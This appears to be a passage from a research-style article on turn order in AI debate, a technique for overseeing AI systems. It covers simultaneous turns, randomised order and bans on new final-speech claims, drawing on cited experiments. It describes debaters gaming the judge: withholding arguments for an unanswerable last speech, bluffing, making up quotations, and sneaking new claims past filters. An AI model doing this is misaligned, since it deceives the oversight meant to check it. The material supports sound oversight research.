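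With perfect debaters, for any fixed number of alternating speeches, some larger fixed number of simultaneous exchanges can settle the same questions. Real debates have few rounds and imperfect debaters, so a designer may not be able to make the debate long enough.

### A direct comparison from 2024

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared simultaneous and sequential turns on nine sets of 128 questions. In three sets, the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Five others had no hidden text and covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one included images. The debaters were copies of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. The judges were the same model and three weaker ones, including GPT-3.5. All of these models are now far behind current systems.

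The researchers found no significant difference in judge accuracy, which is evidence against a large difference but not a small one. If judges are right about 70% of the time, the margin of error on the difference is roughly five percentage points for the five sets without a hidden text or images, and six or seven points for the three with a hidden text. Using the same questions in both formats would narrow these margins somewhat.

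Another of their tests may explain why the format made so little difference. Reducing the debates from three rounds to one also had no significant effect on accuracy. In a single simultaneous round, the debaters make only opening statements and never reply to each other. If removing every reply did not measurably reduce accuracy, delaying replies by a round was unlikely to. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how much simultaneous turns reduce accuracy in debates where replies do help the judge.

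The judges may have failed to use the replies. The researchers examined 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 of them about logic puzzles. In 11 of those 12, the judge made a logical error of its own. The losing debater often identified the flaw in its opponent's argument, but the judge didn't act on it.

The researchers also ran debates with the answers and the speaking places swapped. Using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy. Judges often preferred the answer in one position, more so in debates than when they answered alone or heard from a single AI, and this preference remained when the researchers used both orders. In the standard simultaneous format, neither debater could have gained by reading the other's speech first, so a preference for one position must come from how the judge handles the order or labels of the answers, which simultaneous turns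 don't address.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suggested that further rounds might help more after training, if models learned to use them to answer their opponents' claims.

### Studies that adopted simultaneous turns

Other researchers have used simultaneous turns without comparing them with sequential ones. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reports on versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B trained to debate in a two-round simultaneous format. The debaters argued about short stories that the judge could read only through their quotations. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in the debater's answer at the end. Judge accuracy rose by four percentage points during training.

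This shows that training with simultaneous turns can work, but not that it works better than training with sequential turns. It also partly answers the concern that the simultaneous game would be hard to learn. The researchers first trained a model to imitate existing debates, then trained further versions to win. Two of these beat the imitation model 76% and 79% of the time, and the version they chose narrowly beat both.

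In one sample debate, the debaters disagree about why a family in a story is travelling. One says the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and the other says they want to make money. Each opens with a quotation from the story, then uses its last speech to accuse the other of misinterpreting its own quotation. Neither can respond to the other's last speech, so the judge has to assess both accusations without hearing a defence.

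The researchers also tested double consultancy, a format without replies. Two AI systems argue for different answers without seeing each other's speeches, and the judge reads both cases together. This closed most of the accuracy gap between debate and a format where the judge hears only one AI, which might be defending the wrong answer. Most of the benefit of debate here seems to have come from hearing both sides rather than from the replies.

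Delaying replies may therefore have done little harm in these debates. But the format may have made the replies weak, since each debater could reply only once and nobody could check that reply. A sequential version would help separate these explanations. Accuracy also rose with training in debate but not in double consultancy, so replies may become more useful as debaters improve. But the models in double consultancy had been trained to persuade a judge without an opponent, which could also explain the difference in accuracy gains.

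Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their 2026 study of human and AI judges to avoid favouring the second speaker. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 debated 100 questions about little-known topics in science and technology, each giving three short speeches per debate. The researchers prepared every debate in both reading orders.

The 16-point rise in human accuracy therefore came from simultaneous debates. When people could question a single AI arguing for one answer, their accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a change that could easily be due to chance. People evidently corrected many of their mistakes despite late replies and unanswered last speeches.

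Results for AI judges varied widely. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. Google's small open model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72% to 48%. These judges already knew many of the answers, so they had less room to improve than the human judges. To test whether debate can change a judge's beliefs, the researchers also instructed AI judges to start with true or false beliefs about each topic, which brought their initial accuracy close to 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved by ten points and GPT-4o by seven, while Claude Sonnet 4 hardly changed.

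Since all these judges read simultaneous debates, the format alone can't explain why some improved and others got worse, though it might affect some judges more than others. A model that struggles to match a reply to a speech from the previous round could do better with sequential turns, but the study included no sequential debates to test this.

### Committing to an answer in advance

Designers can also limit tailoring by making debaters commit to their answers before they argue, then take turns as usual. Irving and colleagues tested this in 2018 with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few of its pixels. Two programs could see the whole image. One argued for the correct digit, and the other tried to make the judge choose a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel at a time, until they had revealed four or six in total,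 and couldn't lie about what a pixel showed.

In one version, the liar had to name its digit before the first pixel was revealed. In the other, it won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could change its target during the game. The table shows how often the honest side won.

| Pixels | Liar commits in advance | Honest side moves first | Honest side moves last | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | No | 51.0% | 68.4% | 17.4 points |
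| 4 | Yes | 83.8% | 86.7% | 2.9 points |
| 6 | No | 67.4% | 81.5% | 14.1 points |
| 6 | Yes | 87.4% | 90.4% | 3.0 points |

Commitment raised the honest side's win rate, averaged over both orders, from 59.7% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 74.4% to 88.9% with six. The researchers played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and counted a win for the liar if any of them succeeded, so the liar's losses were not just the result of picking a bad lie.

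Commitment also removed most of the advantage of moving last. Part of the reduction came from the honest side now winning most games in either order, which left less room for a gap. But the advantage also shrank when measured in odds. Moving last roughly doubled the honest side's odds of winning without commitment, and raised them by only about 30% with it. A liar that hasn't committed can wait to see which wrong digit the revealed pixels make most plausible, while a committed liar can use its last pixel only to support the digit it named.

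Commitment to an answer may be less effective in debates that use language, because a debater can keep its answer and change its reasons. The critic in the booking debate argued throughout that the program was wrong, but still switched to a new objection in its last speech. Preventing that would have required the critic to commit to its objections as well.

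## Randomised and symmetric turn order

Simultaneous turns change what a debater can see before it writes. A designer can also keep alternating turns and use one of four procedures to share out the last speech more evenly. These procedures are easy to confuse because each swaps the speakers in some way, but they don't all address the same sources of the last speaker's advantage.

- Random draw: the software tosses a coin before the debate to decide who speaks first.
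- Reversed rerun: the debaters hold the whole debate twice, once in each order, and write new speeches the second time.
- Mirrored order: one debater opens and closes, and the other gives both speeches in between (A-B-B-A).
- Swapped transcript: the debaters hold one debate, and the judge reads it twice, the second time with the two speeches in each round exchanged.

Swapping the order of two speeches makes sense only if the debaters wrote them simultaneously. In the booking debate, the critic attacked line 6 after reading the proposer's speech about line 14. If the software swapped those speeches, the judge would read the attack first, and the proposer would seem to have ignored an objection it had not yet seen. The swap would remove any benefit the critic gets from being read last, but the critic would still have tailored its attack to the proposer's speech, and the attack would still have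 no reply. With simultaneous turns, neither speech in a round depends on the other, so the judge can read them in either order.

A mirrored order, A-B-B-A, balances a judge's recency bias if that bias grows by the same amount with each speech. In A-B-A-B, B's speeches come later on average, but in the mirrored order both sides have the same average position. However, only the last speech goes unanswered, and A gives it, just as the side that opens also speaks last in American policy debate. B's two speeches also amount to one long speech, because A says nothing between them. The designer therefore still needs to choose at random who plays A.

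### What a random draw does to the reward

Let *p* + *d* be a debater's chance of winning when it speaks last, and *p* − *d* its chance when it speaks first. With a fair draw, its average chance is

½(*p* + *d*) + ½(*p* − *d*) = *p*.

Over many debates, a random draw for turn order gives neither side an advantage from its position. But one side still speaks last in each debate, which raises its chance of winning by *d*. In the earlier example, the true side wins 90% of debates when it speaks last and 50% when it speaks first, so *p* is 70% and *d* is 20 percentage points. The draw leaves judge accuracy at 70% and only prevents the last speech from always helping the same model, answer or role.

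In training, the draw adds an element of luck to the reward. If a win scores 1 and a loss scores 0, the variance of the reward, a measure of how widely it scatters around its average, is *p*(1 − *p*). This has two parts:

*p*(1 − *p*) = *d*² + [*p*(1 − *p*) − *d*²].

The speaking order contributes *d*² of the total, and everything else that affects the verdict contributes the rest. In the example, the order contributes 0.04 of the total 0.21, or about a fifth.

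The draw's share of the variance can be much larger. In the feature debates of *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, the draw takes place after the debaters announce their answers. In the accounts example, where whoever argued second gained 0.5 at the other's expense, two perfect debaters each have an average payoff of 0, and the draw accounts for all of the variance.

This luck can distort training when the method compares several attempts at the same question. An attempt in which the debater speaks last has a 2*d* higher chance of winning than an equally good attempt in which it speaks first. The developer can avoid this by drawing the turn order once for the whole group, so that the debater speaks in the same position in every attempt.

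Randomising the turn order gives each side the last turn equally often only over many debates. In ten debates, there is about a one in three chance that one side or the other speaks last at least seven times. In a small experiment, it is better to debate each question twice, once in each order.

### Why debaters still withhold arguments

If the turn order is drawn at random before the debate begins, the debater that gets the last turn can save an argument for it, just as it could under a fixed order. Two separately trained debaters would each speak last in half of their debates, and both would learn to exploit the last turn. In self-play training, the same model plays both sides, so it practises speaking last in every debate, regardless of the draw.

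The designer could instead wait and draw the order of the final round just before it begins. An argument that a reply would rebut with probability *r* still goes unrebutted with probability 1 − *r* if the debater makes it early. If the debater saves it for the final round, there is an even chance that nobody can reply, so the argument goes unrebutted with probability

½ + ½(1 − *r*) = 1 − *r*/2.

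With a late draw, each debater still gains *r*/2 by waiting, whereas when both know the order in advance, the last speaker gains *r* and its opponent gains nothing. The late draw halves the largest incentive to withhold, but gives both debaters a reason to withhold.

### Proposer-critic debate

Randomising the turn order, or rerunning the debate with the order reversed, works only if either side can speak first. In proposer-critic debate, the proposer must submit a program before the critic can criticise it, so the designer can change only who speaks last.

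With two speeches each, the usual order is proposer, critic, proposer, critic. Swapping the last two speeches gives a mirrored order, in which the critic speaks twice in a row and the proposer speaks last. In the booking debate, the proposer could then answer the critic's false claim about text order by citing line 3. But a proposer with a wrong program could use the same speech to bluff, and the critic could not answer. Adding a rebuttal after a single proposal and critique would also let the proposer speak last, but the proposer would then have two speeches and the critic one.

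Drawing lots to decide who speaks last averages the incentives of the two formats. The proposer's incentive is *c* − *b*, defined earlier as the amount by which writing a correct program raises its chance of winning. Suppose this is 0.15 when the critic speaks last and 0.40 when the proposer does. If the proposer writes its program before the draw, and the debaters behave in each format as they would without a draw, its incentive is the average, 0.275. A draw can never beat the better format on this measure, so it is mainly useful to a designer who doesn't know which format is better.

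Choosing the last speaker at random would also balance the lean towards rejection when the critic speaks last against the lean towards acceptance when the proposer does. The overall rejection rate might then look reasonable even though the closing turn had influenced every verdict. Swapping which model plays each role wouldn't help, because the critic would still speak at the same point.

### Early experiments with swapped transcripts

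The debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had three simultaneous rounds and concerned science-fiction stories that the judge could not read. Each question had a correct answer and a tempting wrong one. The AI judges read every transcript in two versions, one with the correct answer as A and its defender's speech first in each round, and the other with the correct answer as B and its defender's speech second. While writing, each debater saw its own speeches listed first, so its position in the judge's transcript did not affect its view of the debate.

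The researchers separately had the debaters swap answers to compare the models' skill, since some answers are easier to defend than others. This doesn't correct a judge's position bias, and swapping the order of the transcript doesn't account for differences in difficulty between answers.

A judge's accuracy could change sharply between the two versions. The bias was largest in GPT-3.5-Turbo and much smaller in GPT-4-Turbo and in human judges. GPT-4-Base, which lacks the later training that turns a model into an assistant, always chose answer A.

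A judge that always chooses A is right exactly 50% of the time across both versions. The second reading reveals the bias but doesn't produce a useful verdict. If the researchers had randomly picked one version of each debate, accuracy would also have been about 50%, but no single verdict would have shown any sign of the bias.

The judge's confidence is not a reliable warning either. GPT-4-Turbo was less confident on average when the swap reversed its choice, but the researchers report that in 25% of cases it was more than 98% confident despite the reversal.

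Debate still raised the accuracy of AI judges from 48% to 76% and that of human judges from 60% to 88%. The researchers randomised the positions of the answers for human judges instead of showing them both versions, because people might remember a debate from an earlier reading.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that using both orders didn't significantly change average accuracy, and concluded that randomising the positions was enough. That is reasonable if the goal is only to estimate average accuracy, but someone who has to act on a particular verdict still needs a second reading in the other order to check whether the order changes it. Newer models have since replaced all the judges used in these experiments, so we can't infer much from the results about how strong the bias is today.

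*Debate-to-Detect* (2025) checks scores as well as winners. Its debaters argue whether a news item is real or fake. The researchers changed the speaking order for 100 real and 100 fake items, compared the scores on a 35-point scale, and counted a difference of up to five points as strong consistency. Five points may be enough to change the winner of a close debate, so this tolerance could hide some reversals.

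### Speaking order among cooperating models

Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 examine speaking order among models that discuss a question together, with no separate judge picking a winner. These experiments therefore don't measure the final-rebuttal advantage, but they show how speaking order can change what models go on to write.

In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The three models took turns for four rounds on multiple-choice questions, and the majority of their final answers became the group's answer. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on about 800 questions. They ran separate debates with the strong model speaking first and with it speaking last. They call these two orders mirrored, but neither is an A-B-B-A order within a single debate.

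Influence was measured on the questions where the strong and weak models gave different answers when working alone and the group ended up with one of those answers. The group adopted the strong model's answer 80% of the time when that model spoke first and 59% when it spoke last. Group accuracy was 68.8% and 66.4% respectively.

Here the first speaker had the advantage, probably because the other models tended to agree with what they had read. When the researchers told the strong model to be less agreeable while speaking last, its influence rose by about ten percentage points and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. A debater rewarded for beating its opponent has much less reason to agree, so this advantage may not appear in AI debate.

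Xu and colleagues also describe an experiment by Zhang and colleagues (2026), who changed only the order in which models read opinions that others had written independently. The later opinions had more influence. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but the results suggest that changing who speaks first can have the opposite effect to rearranging finished text. Swapping the order of speeches in a finished transcript is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the debate with the speaking order reversed.

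The effect also depends on which models are talking. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) had pairs of models discuss 1,000 everyday moral dilemmas from Reddit for up to four rounds, stopping once they agreed. The table shows how often Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 agreed in the first round.

| Order | Agreement in round one |
|---|---|
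| Simultaneous | 66% |
| Claude first, then GPT | Nearly 90% |
| GPT first, then Claude | 40% |

GPT tended to adopt a verdict it had just read, while Claude showed almost no such tendency. When they wrote simultaneously, GPT changed its initial verdict on only 3% of dilemmas and Claude on 28%. A developer therefore can't assume that the effect of order measured for one pair of models holds for another. In a further test with simultaneous turns, Sachdeva and van Nuenen told the models to prioritise convincing their opponent. The models then changed their verdicts and reached agreement less often, which is another reason not to apply these figures to opposed debaters.

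Order may matter less in a long discussion. Bandaru, Bindley and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing Political Bias in LLMs through Structured Multi-Agent Debate*, tried all six speaking orders for a Republican, a Democrat and a neutral persona. The two partisan personas tried to influence the neutral one, and a separate model scored everyone's attitudes but didn't choose a winner. On abortion, climate change and gun violence, the order had a significant effect on average attitudes. All three personas started further to the right when the Republican opened, and further to the left when the Democrat did. The difference had mostly disappeared by the closing statements, after ten rounds. Debates of two or three rounds may be too short for that to happen.

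The software can also draw a new order for every round. With two debaters and two rounds, this produces an alternating order half the time and a mirrored order the other half. In *The impact of multi-agent debate protocols on debate quality*, Zargari Marandi (2026) shuffled the order this way for three models discussing inflation, to keep a fixed order from affecting the results. The models' forecasts converged more in another version, which favoured models whose contributions a judge model had ranked highly. But that version also silenced the lowest-ranked model in the second round, which may explain the difference. The experiment had no fixed-order condition, so it can't show whether shuffling helped.

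### What each procedure costs

The table gives the number of model calls for a debate with two speeches from each side, assuming one call per speech or verdict.

| Procedure | Calls for speeches | Calls for verdicts | Can the verdicts conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 4 | 1 | No |
| Reversed rerun | 8 | 2 | Yes |
| Mirrored order | 4 | 1 | No |
| Swapped transcript | 4 | 2 | Yes |

A mirrored order takes no extra resources but requires an even number of rounds, because each speech in the first half must have a counterpart by the same debater in the second half. A debate with three speeches per debater therefore can't use it.

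A reversed rerun doubles the cost and leaves some debates unresolved. If the two verdicts are independent, the chance that they conflict is

2*p*(1 − *p*) + 2*d*².

In the same example, the true side wins both debates 45% of the time, loses both 5% of the time, and wins only one the other 50% of the time. When the two verdicts agree, they are right 90% of the time. But if a coin toss settles the split cases, overall accuracy falls back to 70%. The rerun helps identify the more reliable verdicts, but it doesn't raise the judge's overall accuracy.

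A conflict doesn't prove that speaking order changed the verdict, because with the same *p* and no order effect, 42% of pairs would still conflict by chance. Real verdicts on the same question are also unlikely to be independent, because some questions mislead the judge in either order. Conflicts would then be rarer, and agreement would be less reliable than 90%.

In training, the developer can give each debater half the reward when the verdicts conflict. If there is money for two debates on a question, reversing the speaking order in the second gives an average reward with lower variance than drawing both orders at random (0.085 versus 0.105 in the example).

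Judging a swapped transcript adds only one judge call. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, the strongest debaters wrote at least 16 candidate speeches for each turn, or 96 for a three-round debate, so a second reading added negligible computation. In the same paper, taking the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts raised accuracy by four percentage points. Repeated verdicts reduce random errors but do not remove position bias if the judge always reads the speeches in the same order. Alternating the two versions of the transcript between votes would address both problems.

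## Forbidding new claims in the last speech

A ban on new claims in the last speech stops the last speaker from saving an argument for it. They can only defend earlier points and answer the opponent. Giving debaters more equal turns at speaking last doesn't stop whoever speaks last from holding an argument back.

### The rule and its hard cases

A claim may appear in the last speech only if it meets at least one of two conditions:

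- it appeared earlier in the debate, or
- it answers the opponent's latest speech.

In the booking debate, the critic's claim that line 6 sorts times as text meets neither condition. The critic had not made it before, and the proposer had just explained that line 14 keeps the later of two end times. The ban would also exclude late attacks by the critics that learned through self-play to approve a solution in their first speech and condemn it in their last.

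The ban on new claims matters only if the last speaker has had an earlier turn. When each side speaks only once, the critic's speech answers the proposer's, so every objection counts as a reply and the ban excludes nothing.

It isn't always obvious whether a claim is new. The critic's original example of a short booking inside a long one was 9:00 to 12:00 followed by 10:00 to 11:00. Suppose the critic adds 13:00 to 17:00 followed by 14:00 to 15:00 in its last speech. The proposer's answer about line 14 covers both examples equally well, so the new one does no harm. A workable test for a new example of an old argument is whether the transcript already contains an answer to it.

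The ban restricts what the last speaker can bluff about, but it doesn't prevent bluffing. Suppose the critic's new example is 22:00 to midnight followed by 22:30 to 23:00. The critic says the program stores midnight as zero, so line 14 will treat 23:00 as the later end time. The proposer's answer doesn't cover this, but the ban allows the claim because it responds to what the proposer has just said about line 14. If the program actually stores a midnight finish as 1,440 minutes, the claim is false and nobody gets to point that out.

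An honest reply can also require new evidence. Suppose the critic raises text order just before the proposer gives the last speech. To answer, the proposer needs to introduce line 3, which converts the times into minutes. A ban on all new evidence would block that reply and reward the critic for attacking late. The detective debates in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* had this stricter rule.

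A debater might also use the last speech to strengthen an old claim. The critic might first say that the program could mishandle some nested bookings, then say that it fails on every list containing one. The proposer may have ignored the weaker claim because it seemed harmless, so the judge should hold the critic to the original version. Otherwise a critic could open with "there may be a problem with the sort" and save the details for the end.

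### What the last speaker can still gain

The ban requires each side to make its new claims in speeches that the opponent can answer. If each side gives two speeches, the critic must raise its objections in the second speech of the debate, and the proposer must introduce its last new points in the third.

As before, *r* is the probability that the opponent can rebut a claim if it gets a turn. Suppose the debater who made the claim can undo that rebuttal with probability *s* if it gets another turn. The critic's claim then survives with these probabilities:

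- 1, if it makes the claim in its last speech and there is no ban
- 1 − *r*(1 − *s*), if it makes the claim in its first speech.

If *r* is 0.8 and *s* is 0.25, the ban reduces the claim's chance of surviving from 100% to 40%. A claim the proposer first makes in its second speech survives with probability 1 − *r*, or 20%, because the critic can answer it and the proposer has no turn left to defend it. The last speaker therefore keeps part of its advantage. Since nobody can answer the last speaker's final defence, *s* also includes false defences that succeed only because the judge doesn't notice the errors.

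If both debaters write their last speeches simultaneously and obey the ban on new claims, every claim from the previous round gets one reply and no further defence, so neither side has the last speaker's remaining advantage. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener offsets the last speaker's advantage in a related way, by accepting only certain counterarguments as winning replies.

### Policy debate and trials

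American policy debate, a competition between teams of two, has long used a version of the ban. The affirmative team defends a plan and the negative team opposes it. Each speaker gives a constructive speech, which can introduce arguments, and later a rebuttal, which should develop arguments the teams have already made.

The teams alternate during the constructive speeches, starting with the affirmative. The order flips for the rebuttals, so the eight speeches run A-N-A-N-N-A-N-A. The affirmative team speaks first and last, but it has to answer two negative speeches in a row. With the usual high-school times of eight minutes for a constructive speech and five for a rebuttal, it has five minutes to answer 13 minutes of argument.

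The negative team gives the last constructive speech, and the affirmative has two rebuttals to answer it. Judges apply the ban on new claims flexibly. Nearly all let the affirmative introduce new evidence and arguments in its first rebuttal, especially to answer new points from the two negative speeches before it. They are stricter about the final affirmative speech, in which the team generally has to stick to arguments from its first rebuttal. Debaters disagree about how far the final speech can expand on points the team barely mentioned in its first rebuttal.

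The negative team can't object after the final speech. It can use its own last speech to warn the judge about new arguments, but predicting those arguments and answering them in advance usually works better.

Win rates for the two sides would roughly indicate whether the affirmative's last word and the negative's two consecutive speeches cancel out. But win rates also depend on the topic and the affirmative's choice of plan, so an even split wouldn't prove that the ban works.

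Policy debate suggests that a ban would also have the side effect of encouraging an AI critic to list every possible objection in its first speech, then concentrate on whichever ones the proposer answered worst. Policy debate judges usually treat an unanswered argument as conceded, so teams benefit from making many arguments early. Some debaters speak at about 300 words a minute to fit more in.

A word limit would restrain this, but Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and concluded that these left the critic too little room to explain subtle errors. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and occasionally dominated the debate despite the limit.

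American courts have comparable limits. The side with the burden of proof presents its evidence first and may call rebuttal witnesses after the defence has finished. Those witnesses generally have to answer something the defence raised, and the judge can exclude evidence that belonged in the opening case. In federal criminal trials, the prosecution also gives both the first and last closing arguments. Appeal courts usually refuse to consider an argument that a party first raises in its reply brief.

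In a jury trial, the judge decides which evidence the jury may consider, and the jury decides the verdict. A policy debate judge does both jobs, so they have already heard a new argument before deciding to ignore it. AI debate could follow either arrangement.

### Requiring a complete opening speech

The critic could get around the basic ban by presenting a new claim as a reply to the proposer's second speech. Suppose that speech begins, "Once the bookings are in order, line 14 keeps the later end time." The critic could say that its claim about text order answers the words "in order", even though the proposer had already described the sort in its first speech.

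A stricter version, which researchers discussed in 2026, closes this loophole. Each side must set out its full case in its first speech. Any later argument must either come from that speech or respond directly to a new development. The critic could have challenged the sort in its first speech, so it can't do so in its last. The rule would still allow the midnight example, because the proposer first mentioned line 14 in its second speech.

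One objection is that designers need a strong reason for every rule they add, because extra rules and roles make debate harder to analyse and may weaken self-play, which is simplest when both sides play the same game. This objection is weaker against a ban that applies equally to both sides, particularly in proposer-critic debate, where the roles already differ. But "new" has no exact definition in ordinary language, so any proof about how perfect debaters would behave under the ban would have to assume a referee who always recognises a new claim.

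Another objection is that if the opening speech must contain the whole argument, debate can settle only questions whose full justification the judge can check at once. In the debate about counting primes, Alice would need an impossibly long speech to state her count for every range of numbers. That debate works because she reveals only the counts that Bob's challenges make relevant. For a fast judge that can also make random choices, the questions whose full justification it can check at once form a class called MA, which most complexity theorists believe is much smaller than the class of questions that long alternating debates can settle.

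The exception for new developments avoids much of this problem, because each of Alice's splits is a new development that Bob can still answer. A ban on new claims in such debates could require every speech to address the part currently in dispute and forbid Bob from going back to an earlier split. Requiring a complete opening speech makes more sense in short debates, where each side can state its whole case.

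The same discussion also raised the option of letting a debater give up part of its reward for an extra turn, so that it could answer a new claim instead of the rules forbidding the claim.

### Four ways to enforce the ban

A designer can tell the judge to ignore new claims, have a separate model remove them, make the last speaker cite the speech that each point answers, or let the opponent object.

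| Method | Extra model calls | What the judge reads |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to the judge | 0 | The whole last speech |
| Filter model | 1 | The speech without the claims the filter removes |
| Citations checked by software | 0 | The points with valid citations |
| Objection and ruling | 2 | The speech without the claims a referee removes |

Enforcement doesn't have to be perfect, but it must catch enough new claims that waiting no longer pays. Suppose it catches a share *f* of them, and the debate turns on a single claim. A critic that saves the claim for its last speech wins with probability 1 − *f*, and one that makes it early wins with probability 1 − *r*(1 − *s*). Waiting therefore pays whenever

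*f* < *r*(1 − *s*).

With the earlier numbers, enforcement has to catch at least 60% of new claims. If the opponent could always refute a new claim and the critic could never repair it, enforcement would have to catch 100%. Enforcement therefore has to be most reliable for the claims least likely to survive a challenge.

A penalty makes this easier. If a win is worth 1 and a critic that gets caught loses both the debate and an additional *k* in reward, waiting benefits the critic only when *f*(1 + *k*) < *r*(1 − *s*). With *k* = 0.5, catching 40% of new claims would be enough in the example. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues enforced their word limits similarly, with a penalty that grew with the number of excess words.

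Simply telling the debaters to obey the ban is unlikely to work in training. Critics trained by the same researchers became equally adversarial whether their prompt asked them to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution, because the reward influenced them more than the prompt did.

A filter model compares the last speech with the rest of the debate and deletes any new claims. It only has to judge whether a claim is new, which should usually be easier than judging whether it is true. But it can also delete an honest reply, such as the proposer's first mention of line 3. During training, debaters may learn to get a new objection past the filter by introducing it with "as I said earlier".

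Citations are easier to check. Each point could begin with an exact quotation from the speech it answers, and ordinary software could confirm that the quotation is real. That would catch made-up quotations of the opponent, a trick similar to one that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' critic learned to use against a weakened judge. But the software can't check whether the point answers the quotation, so a model would still have to do that. For example, the critic could quote the proposer's sentence about line 14 and then attack line 6.

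The opponent has the strongest incentive to spot a new claim. After the last speech, it could mark the passages it considers new, and a referee could decide which ones to remove. The opponent must not explain why a claim is false, because that would give it another speech. The rules also need to discourage it from objecting to everything, for example with a small penalty for each objection the referee rejects.

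### Evidence from jurors

The simplest method is to tell the debate judge to ignore new claims in the last speech, but research on jurors suggests this is unreliable. When a witness in an American trial mentions something the jury isn't supposed to hear, the trial judge can give an instruction to disregard, which tells jurors to ignore particular evidence they have already been exposed to (Sklansky, 2013). A debate judge who reads the last speech and then tries to ignore the new claims in it faces the same task.

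*The Impact on Juror Verdicts of Judicial Instruction to Disregard Inadmissible Evidence* (Steblay, Hosch and colleagues, 2006) combined the results of 48 studies with 8,474 participants. Inadmissible evidence reliably moved verdicts toward the side it supported, and telling jurors to ignore it didn't eliminate the effect. Jurors may comply better if the judge explains why the evidence is inadmissible.

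A debate judge could convincingly explain a ban on new claims in the last speech by saying that the opponent has had no chance to check them. In many trials, the reason for excluding evidence has less to do with whether it is true, as when police obtained a genuine recording illegally. Some jurors care more about reaching an accurate verdict than about following the rules, and use any evidence that seems relevant. The explanation for the debate rule is about accuracy, so it might persuade such people.

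*Who is Afraid of the Pink Elephant?* (Engel, Golder and Rahal, 2024) compared several kinds of instruction in experiments with 1,432 people in the United States. Participants heard evidence about a man accused of theft and, in some versions, arson. Some also learned that he had been convicted or suspected before, and others learned what he had said on an illegally recorded phone call. The information about his past had no significant effect on verdicts, but the phone call had a strong effect.

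The researchers then tried four remedies:

- telling participants to ignore the evidence
- acknowledging that this is difficult and asking them to counteract its influence
- explaining why ignoring it matters for a fair trial
- offering a bonus for reaching the same verdict as most people who had never heard it.

The remedies reduced the effect of the phone call but didn't remove it. Even people with a financial incentive to imagine they had never heard the evidence couldn't fully do so. Engel and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which jurors were told the evidence was unreliable, and suggest that such reasons may help persuade jurors to ignore it. Unreliability is also closer to the reason a debate judge could give.

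In two experiments by Pickel, Karam and Warner (2009), mock jurors were able to ignore neutral evidence but not unusual evidence. A debater choosing which argument to withhold would probably pick a striking one, the kind jurors found harder to ignore.

Steblay and colleagues also found that when someone challenges evidence but the judge admits it, the evidence significantly affects verdicts because the dispute draws attention to it. If a debate judge sees an objection fail, the disputed claim may influence the judge more than if no one had objected. A separate referee can prevent this by ruling on objections before the judge reads the last speech.

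These studies are about people, and an AI judge may respond differently to instructions, but results from AI debates also give some reason for caution about relying on them. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) told AI judges to check solutions themselves and be critical of both sides. The judges still appeared to follow the critic much of the time. For one pair of Qwen models, the judge's recall, roughly its rate of recognising whether a solution was correct, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. This gap may partly arise because critics make more mistakes on harder problems.

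If an AI judge reads something it shouldn't, a developer can delete the passage and run a copy of the judge that has never seen it, whereas the only complete remedy for a jury is a new trial with new jurors.

### Cutting rebuttals altogether

A designer who doubts that any of these methods will work could remove the last speech instead. The more judges learn from rebuttals, the more this would harm their decisions.

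Elasky and colleagues compared full debates with versions in which the judge saw only the proposer's solution and the critic's opening assessment. They also tested judges who saw the solution alone. The scores below are macro-F1, which combines a judge's performance on correct and incorrect solutions. For each of the two groups,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

For correct solutions, precision is the share of solutions the judge approves that are correct, and recall is the share of correct solutions that the judge approves. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for correct and incorrect solutions. If 60% of solutions are correct, a judge who approves everything has an accuracy of 60% but a macro-F1 of 0.375, because the F1 score for incorrect solutions is zero.

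| Task | Debater / judge | Full debate | Without rebuttals | Solution alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash | 0.906 | 0.896 | 0.719 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 / 4.5 | 0.773 | 0.761 | 0.621 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.690 | 0.709 | 0.641 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.746 | 0.727 | 0.750 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.575 | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B / 35B | 0.833 | 0.846 | 0.661 |
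| Code | gpt-oss-120B / 20B | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.789 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | 0.739 | 0.752 | 0.729 |

Full debate scored higher in four rows and lower in four, and the average difference was less than 0.01. The critic's opening assessment had a much larger effect. On code, for instance, it raised the larger Qwen pair's score from 0.661 to 0.846. In their earlier paper, Elasky and colleagues report that adding rebuttals left 94–99% of verdicts unchanged in the three pairings where debate helped.

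These critics had little reason to withhold arguments, because they were free to agree with the proposer, nobody had trained them to win, and both debaters could see the critic's reasons from the start. The two sides also wrote their rebuttals at the same time. The results suggest that cooperative critics say most of what matters in their opening assessment, so dropping the rebuttals does little harm. They don't show what would happen with a critic that had learned to save its best argument.

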